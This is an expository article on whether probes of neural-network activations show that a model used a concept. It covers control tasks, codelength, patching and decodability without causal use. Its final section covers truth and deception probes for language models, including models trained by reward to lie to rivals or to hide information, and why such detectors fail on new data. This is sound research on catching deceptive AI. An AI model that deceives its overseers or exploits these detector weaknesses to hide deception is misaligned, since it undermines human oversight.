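# Can concept probes show that a model used a concept? Checking explanations against activations

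## What it means for a model to use a concept

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a property people can name, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes the sentence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have worked with probes since about 2015. They first used them to find where a network represents different kinds of information, and now also use them to check explanations. When a model explains its own answer in words, or a separate tool names the concepts behind it, a researcher can probe the network for those concepts and judge the explanation by whether they are found. This assumes that the network relied on any concept a probe can find, which may be wrong.

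### Activations, probes and patches

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector, partly using information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a probability for every token it could produce next.

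A single entry of an activation seldom means anything a person could put into words. Individual neurons tend to respond to several kinds of input, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many researchers therefore start by choosing a concept, a property that people can name and label in inputs, and give every input a value for it, such as singular or plural, noun or verb, true or false. The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black stone" and "white stone", and 99 per cent when they were "my stone" and "your stone". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about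 how a network encodes a concept is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the concept.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe to deep learning as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter runs the network on many labelled inputs, stores the activation h at one layer, and fits a classifier p = softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a concept with two values, this amounts to drawing a flat boundary through the space of activations and checking which side h falls on. Training adjusts only the probe's weights W and offsets b and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers at many points in a system. If a probe predicts the concept well on new inputs, the concept is decodable from that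 layer.

Their results show that a good probe score needs interpretation. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they examined. No layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, so the error fell because the later layers arrange the information in a way that a flat boundary can separate more easily. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent through layers of random weights, which shows that a concept can become easier to decode even when the network has learned nothing.

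A probe only observes activations, while activation patching changes them. The experimenter replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with the corresponding saved one, and records how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The experimenter repeats this across layers and positions. If the score of "Paris" rises, the replaced activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the output. The test only covers differences between the prompts. Since both are in English, it cannot show where the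 model encodes the language. To find that, Heimersheim and Nanda would use saved activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro".

### Having information and using it

Neuroscientists and philosophers of mind have also long had to distinguish reading a state from knowing what it does. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four claims about an internal state: that it carries information about something, that the information bears on the system's goals, that later stages could use the information in that format, and that they do use it. These can vary independently. The output of the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decodable form, even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Linear decoding can show that information is present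 in a simple format, but not that the system uses it. Baker and colleagues point out that even highly relevant, easily decodable information may have no effect on behaviour.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to set three criteria for representation in language models. A network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property on some input. Harding's example is BERT, a language model, further trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes that the model has an internal state that represents the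 word's part of speech, affects the verdict, and can be wrong.

The information criterion is the easiest to test. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the drop in uncertainty about Z from knowing h. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalizes giving the correct label a low probability, is never less than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(Z;h). For example, if Z is whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the two are equally common, then H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about Z.

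Showing that a network uses information about a property Z requires an intervention. In the later and fuller version of the paper, Harding asks the experimenter to alter the activation so that every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the network's own decoding becomes less certain about Z, while probes for all other properties keep roughly their old predictions. If the output then degrades "in an expected way", the network was using the information. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. A shift to 50 per cent each would indicate that the model had been relying on the subject's number. A shift to "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent would not, even if the model now did worse on its task, because it would still favour the singular as strongly as before. Nobody can examine every plausible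 probe or every other property, and Harding presents the definition as an ideal that experiments approximate to different degrees.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter pushes BERT's activation in the opposite direction, towards the true label, so that the probes favour "noun", and again keeps other properties unchanged. If the proposed explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to "grammatical". If the original activations contained no information about part of speech, BERT would lack a representation of that property rather than misrepresent the word.

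Whether this third criterion belongs on the list is disputed. One argument for it comes from the disjunction problem, which philosophers associate with Jerry Fodor and which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats as unavoidable for any theory of representation. Suppose a brain area responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. If representation were only correlation, the area would represent "face or outlet" and would never be mistaken. Baker and colleagues, who discuss this case, make error possible by adding an assumption about the system's task, such as recognising other people, or about the decoder available to later stages.

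Harding wants representation to help explain success and misrepresentation to help explain failure, but *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that neither explains anything by itself, and drops the criterion. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect one. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since a map helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Yetman's own conditions for representation are that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit that information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

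The highway map is consistent with Harding's criterion as worded, because the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the map does misrepresent the side streets. The first version of the paper held that misrepresentation is what explains a failure, but the later version calls it one source of failure among others and allows that an incorrect representation may do no harm. The example is a stronger objection to Harding's test, which would miss the map's error because correcting the side streets would not improve the highway driver's journey. An audit of explanations can leave much of this unresolved, because both philosophers require the information to have an effect. For an audit, it is enough that a network uses a concept on a task when the information its activations carry about the concept affects its output. Only explanations of mistakes, like the one about "waltzes",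 also need an account of misrepresentation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation may be very convincing even if it names a concept the network did not use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

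An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the correct ones would have nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would always misrepresent what the model relied on.

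Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct labels for training a judge. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They call for measuring the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

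### From the explanation to the probe

Suppose an explanation names concept C as a reason for an output. This is a claim that the model used C, but nobody can observe use directly. The weights show exactly which numbers the network multiplies and adds, but not which of those operations concern C. The auditor therefore trains a probe for C as a measurable proxy for use. If the probe finds C in the activations, the explanation passes.

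So far the auditor has evidence for Harding's first criterion, information, but none for the second. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, and they would use probing only to generate hypotheses to test with interventions. The evidence of information also needs checking. The probe may be detecting a property that merely accompanies C, or it may score well because it learned the task itself, a risk that researchers measure with control tasks in which the labels are random. Checking the probe with another probe of the same kind risks making the argument circular.

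A simple example shows how a concept can be decoded from a network's activation without the network using it. Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" after a subject, and its activation has two entries, (h1, h2). The first is the subject's number, +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The second is the subject's gender, +2 for masculine and −2 for feminine. The network outputs "is" when h1 is positive and "are" when h1 is negative, regardless of h2.

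| Subject | h1 (number) | h2 (gender) | Gender probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter | +1 | +2 | masculine | is |
| the waitress | +1 | −2 | feminine | is |
| the waiters | −1 | +2 | masculine | are |
| the waitresses | −1 | −2 | feminine | are |

A linear probe can read gender from the sign of h2 with perfect accuracy. If the four subjects are equally frequent, the activation carries the full 1 bit of information about gender, the same amount it carries about number. Gender is also more prominent, with values 4 apart against 2 for number, and accounts for four fifths of the total variance of the activations. Suppose someone explains the output for "the waitress" by saying that the network produced "is" because the subject is feminine. An auditor who checks this explanation with the gender probe will find "feminine" and approve it, even though it is false.

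Patching reveals the mistake by showing that the output depends on h1, not h2. Replacing h2 for "the waitress" with its value for "the waiter" changes the activation from (+1, −2) to (+1, +2), but the output remains "is". Replacing h1 with its value for "the waitresses" changes the output to "are". These replacements are easy because each concept has its own entry. In a language model, gender may lie along a direction that spans thousands of entries, and the experimenter has to find that direction, often with a probe, before replacing anything.

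## What a probe's accuracy shows, and the controls on it

Probes on real networks are rarely right every time, so an auditor has to decide how to interpret a given score. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They trained probes on 39,832 of the sentences to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and tested them on sentences kept out of training. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2 per cent of the words correctly.

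A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, as Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2022). Researchers compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, of a probe on an untrained network, or, as an upper reference point, of a separate model trained to predict the labels directly from the text. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with random weights and kept only its vectors for individual words, a linear probe still predicted parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can often memorise its label.

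### Control tasks and probe selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The experimenter lists every word type, meaning every distinct word in the text, and gives each one a random label from the same set of 45. Every occurrence of the word then carries that label, whatever the sentence. In one of their illustrations "ran" always has label 10, "cat" has 37 and "dog" has 15. The experimenter trains a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these labels, and scores it on held-out sentences. No network can have learned the labels in advance, because they are random. The probe can do better than chance only by recognising words and memorising the label of each. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

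probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Activations | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
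| ELMo layer 2 | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore come from memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers, and the probe may still be reading part of speech from the activations.

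Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer scores 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there may rely on word identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, adds that the result doesn't confirm this explanation and shows only that it's still an open question which layer represents part of speech better.

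The method suits labels that belong to words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. Later studies have adapted it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed states along a model's written reasoning. A probe might do this well just by recognising how far the reasoning has got, so one of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes scored higher than this control by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, instead puts different words in the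 training and test sets, so memorising a word's label doesn't help on the test.

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across all the training examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models with real labels and averaged 0.332, close to chance, with shuffled ones. This control is much weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, whose random labels follow a rule that a probe can learn on the training sentences and apply to the test sentences. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a probe that memorises freely will fail on new examples. The check can expose an experimental mistake such as test answers leaking into the training data, but not a probe that relies on recognising words.

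### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against the idea that a good probe should be weak. They treat probing as estimating I(Z;h), the information that activations h carry about a property Z. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and the bound is too low by exactly the amount that the probe's probabilities diverge from the true ones. A more powerful probe therefore gives a better estimate if it predicts better. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has "learned the task" and one that has found the property in the activations.

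In the same framework, the activations for a whole sentence almost certainly contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a piece of data can add information about Z. A network computes its activations h from the sentence S, so I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain when activations are vectors of real numbers, one could in principle compute S from h. The inequality then also applies in the other direction, so I(Z;h) = I(Z;S). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would yield findings about language but none about the network.

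Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but in a control task each word has one label, so the best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. They argue that choosing probes for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang found that their more flexible probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Operations" in a company's name, for plurals, and suspected that it was combining unrelated clues. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the flexible probe makes fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe would mislead more often.

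As a replacement, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which remove some information from the activation before probing. For example, replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word removes the influence of context. The gain is the information about Z that this removes, I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h)), where c is the control function. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A fixed word vector left 0.39 bits and an activation from multilingual BERT left 0.23, for a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in only five of the eleven languages they examined. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, even though the true gain cannot be negative. The probes had too little data to extract everything the activations contained, so even this approach depends on how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept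 this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer with the example of an encrypted document. It carries the same information about its topic as the readable original, because mutual information allows unlimited work to break the code, yet the original is plainly more useful. They measure usable information instead, a quantity that depends on a chosen family V of probes:

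I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

Here H_V(Z|h) is the lowest expected loss a probe in V can reach with h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without h. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear probes, a network can increase it by rearranging the information it received.

The encryption example shows why an audit can't rely on an unlimited probe. Suppose an explanation names a concept whose value follows from the prompt. An unlimited probe would find that concept in any activations from which the prompt can be reconstructed, even if the network never used it, so the explanation could never fail the check. A limited probe makes failure possible, but choosing its limits means guessing the format in which the network stores the concept. If the guess is wrong, a linear probe may miss information that is there, as Lee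 and colleagues warn.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, so they don't have to choose how strong the probe should be. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, a plain code uses log₂K bits per label. A good probe shortens the message, because a label it gives probability p takes only −log₂p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it.

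In their online code, Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels in the plain code. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way until Bob has all the labels. If pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total codelength is:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

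For example, take 100 labels with two possible values. Sending the first 10 takes 10 bits. If a probe trained on those gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take about 14 bits, for a total of 24. If the probe has learned nothing and stays at 0.5, the total is 100 bits. A probe that becomes accurate only after seeing most of the data produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need.

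With ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on part of speech and 96.3 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels. Judged by accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the random labels better than the real ones, but the online codelength was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302. On ELMo's first layer, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for part of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while codelength was shorter for part of speech in all ten.

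Codelength can therefore distinguish two probes with similar scores when one needed to be far larger or needed far more data. It also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another of Voita and Titov's experiments, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8 per cent on the first layer of trained ELMo and 95.7 per cent with random weights, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. But a short code can still reflect a regularity that was already in the input.

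### What the input already gives away

The usual way to discount the input is to subtract the score of a probe on plain word vectors from the score on the activations. This can go wrong. Imagine activations that encode part of speech only for ambiguous words and discard it for all the others. Few words are ambiguous, so the probe on these activations would do worse than the one on word vectors, and the difference would be negative, even though the activations contain something the word vectors lack. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, gives the baseline B to both probes:

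conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

One probe receives the baseline joined to the activation, the other receives the baseline joined to zeros, and Perf is each probe's performance. The difference in performance measures what the activation adds to the baseline, and it isn't reduced when the activation lacks information that the baseline has. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input layer fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much deeper layers.

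The method also bears on the dispute about ELMo's two layers:

| Measure for part of speech | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 | Layer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online codelength (kilobits, lower is better) | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| Gain over word vectors by subtraction (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Conditional score (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

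Selectivity is the only measure on which the second layer does better. It falls whenever words are easy to recognise from the activations, even if the probe for the real task doesn't rely on recognising them. It is therefore useful for choosing between probes on the same activations but less reliable for choosing between layers.

In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a simple description of the input, such as the letter sequences in a name, already predicts the target. The ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. For numerical targets the scores are R² values, the share of the target's variance that a prediction accounts for. The fraction of the headroom that a probe recovers is:

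U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Knowing the ceiling keeps a researcher from blaming the network for information missing from the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, and probed them for a measure of the studies' total precision. When the test data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling before the change and 82 per cent after it, so its lower R² does not indicate a worse representation.

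The floor prevents the opposite mistake, crediting the network with something the text gives away. Garg computed floors for four well-known studies of language models:

- **Geography.** Letter sequences in place names predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, and the published probes on Llama-2 recover 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom above that. For places in New York City, the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36 against a floor of 0.33.
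- **Othello.** A description of who placed each stone, without working out which stones later flipped, reaches an accuracy of 0.80. The linear probe for black and white stones scored only 0.74, while the near-perfect one for "my" and "your" stones was well above its floor of 0.81.
- **Truth.** Wording alone predicts the truth of statements comparing two numbers with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy. When Garg trained the floor on such statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.
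- **Users' attributes.** Word sequences in a conversation predict the user's age, gender, education and status with 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy. Probes on the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98.

A high floor doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. The conversations in the study of users' attributes were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation. The results also depend on which simple description the researcher chooses. For the language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can calculate it for most of these targets. Comparing a probe with a floor also won't expose every confusion about what the probe reads, since another property may accompany the concept throughout the data.

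### Decodable but unused, used but hardly decodable

All these measures depend only on inputs, activations and labels, so they leave out whatever the network does after the probed layer. In the small network that chooses between "is" and "are", h1 holds the subject's number and h2 holds its gender. If someone changed the later weights so that the output depended on h2 instead of h1, the network would use gender and ignore number, but h1 and h2 would stay the same. The accuracy, selectivity, codelength, conditional score and headroom for both concepts would therefore not change either. Garg accepts this limit and presents floors and ceilings as a way to judge how much a score could show before anyone intervenes on the network.

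The share of the activations that a concept accounts for cannot show whether the model used it either. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe and reconstructs activations from known properties. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could decode phonetic features that contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. A decodable concept may therefore be a very minor part of what a layer contains. A prominent concept may also go unused, as the most prominent one did in the small network.

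Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment, both main verbs in each of the 69,652 training pairs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network classify the pairs. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense using sentences in the past and the present. The probe's training and test sets shared none of the words that reveal tense, so memorising words could not explain a high score.

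For one network design, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.8 per cent when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had varied normally. The figures were 78.8 and 79.5 per cent for the subject's number, and 75.5 and 76.1 for the object's number, where guessing would give 50. Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, tense accuracy dropped to about 63 per cent, which was still above chance and almost the same for both kinds of training.

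In an artificial version, the networks read strings of letters and only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" later in a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason networks encode it.

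The experiments have limits. The automatic tense labels agreed with the original probing labels only 89 per cent of the time, so the past-tense training set probably included some sentences in other tenses. The networks were also older designs, not transformers. Ravichander and colleagues didn't change tense inside a trained network to see whether the output moved. They showed that training gave the network no reason to use tense, which is strong but indirect evidence that it didn't. *Amnesic Probing* (2021), which removed properties from BERT's activations, likewise found no correlation between probe performance and importance to the task.

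More direct evidence comes from transformers trained on bracket sequences, where researchers can calculate what the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, a distance within the sequence, and which open bracket was the most recent. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

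Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. But Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case where a poor probe score would also mislead. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned the network to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them, until it made no errors. They then compared linear probes for the count with activation patching at each layer.

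In one test, Huang and Chang used an image with a square and a rectangle, and the same image without the rectangle. They copied the activation of the square from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in both images and probes on such patches could not read the count precisely. In the final layers the probes were over 90 per cent accurate, but copying the activation had no effect. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but replacing its activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving partial information about the count from the patches to CLS, and that this transfer is over by the final layers.

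The strength of this evidence varies. At the very end of the network, the answer comes from CLS and shape patches cannot affect it, so the design explains why a count decoded from those patches has no effect. The weak decodability in the middle layers is more surprising, but weak probes may be part of the reason. Huang and Chang had about 750 training images for activations with 768 entries each, and a non-linear probe might have read more. However, their tests with more shapes suggest that the information was incomplete. In one test, copying a rectangle's activation from a three-shape image raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. An auditor who probed the shape patches for the count would have found little in the layers where those patches could change the answer, and would have read it almost perfectly only after they no longer could.

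## Whether a probe reads the concept it is named after

An auditor also needs to know that a probe reads the concept named in the explanation rather than something that accompanies it. The controls described so far don't test what the labels mark. Training finds whatever best separates the examples with one label from those with the other, and the name a researcher gives the result is a hypothesis about what the labels mark. Probes for truth, lying and deception are a good test case because many researchers hope to use them on models whose statements they can't trust.

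### Where the labels come from

One way to train such a probe is to label simple sentences, for example about the locations of cities, as true or false. Ordinary text would be a poor source because, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out, truth in natural text correlates with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs. A probe trained on it may track those instead.

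Another method contrasts two prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The experimenter tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy of a conversation and a deceptive person in the other. Both copies continue with the same inserted reply, such as "The blue whale is the", which stops before the sentence becomes true or false. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the reply. Neither copy contains a completed lie, so the label "deceptive" marks an instruction to play a deceptive person.

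Other probes are trained on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, or on the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?"

### Truth, belief and intent

These labels can refer to three different things, which come apart in familiar cases:

| Case | Statement is true | Speaker believes it | Speaker intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date fact | no | yes | no |
| Actor's line | no | no | no |
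| Ordinary lie | no | no | yes |
| Attempted lie that happens to be true | yes | no | yes |
| Misleading truth | yes | yes | yes |

Easy factual statements can't show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs, because a capable model believes nearly all the true ones. Intent is even harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think, with an opossum playing dead, which may be acting on instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be more like the opossum. Role-play is also hard to label. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, the model answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The test's rules would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith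 and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction.

A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have changed its belief rather than lied.

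Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence of the belief, the model reliably states it once a particular pressure to say otherwise is removed, or the model needed to learn it to do well in training. The third ground is easy to overestimate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned only to say it.

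### Why held-out examples can't settle the question

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a property that accompanied the concept in training will accompany it in the test too.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. If t is the true bit and a is the answer that the rules require, then:

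a = t with an ally, and a = 1 − t with a rival

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for truth (t) and the required answer (a) are identical. The probe could therefore have learned either one, and the researcher can't tell which by testing it on held-out conversations with allies. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

Conversations with rivals can show whether a probe reads truth or the required answer. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every such pair in reverse. Because t and a are opposites in conversations with a rival, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

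Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered every tested rival falsely. At the last layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still decodable, possibly as a copy of the bit in the prompt, so the low score isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

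In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations under the same prompt. One had been trained under that prompt and the other under a differently worded one. On the same rival conversations, the probe trained under that prompt scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

Ordinary datasets show a similar gap. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes within each of ten deception datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. A probe trained with the honest and deceptive instructions averaged only 0.689 across the ten, and scored 0.374 on one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. For Mistral Small, probes trained within each test set averaged 0.93, while an ordinary linear probe trained on the outside collection averaged 0.47.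 The comparison is inexact because the probes trained within each test set read the model's activations at a follow-up question. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, the outside probe scored 0.13 to 0.14, so it was ranking lies and honest answers mostly in reverse rather than at random.

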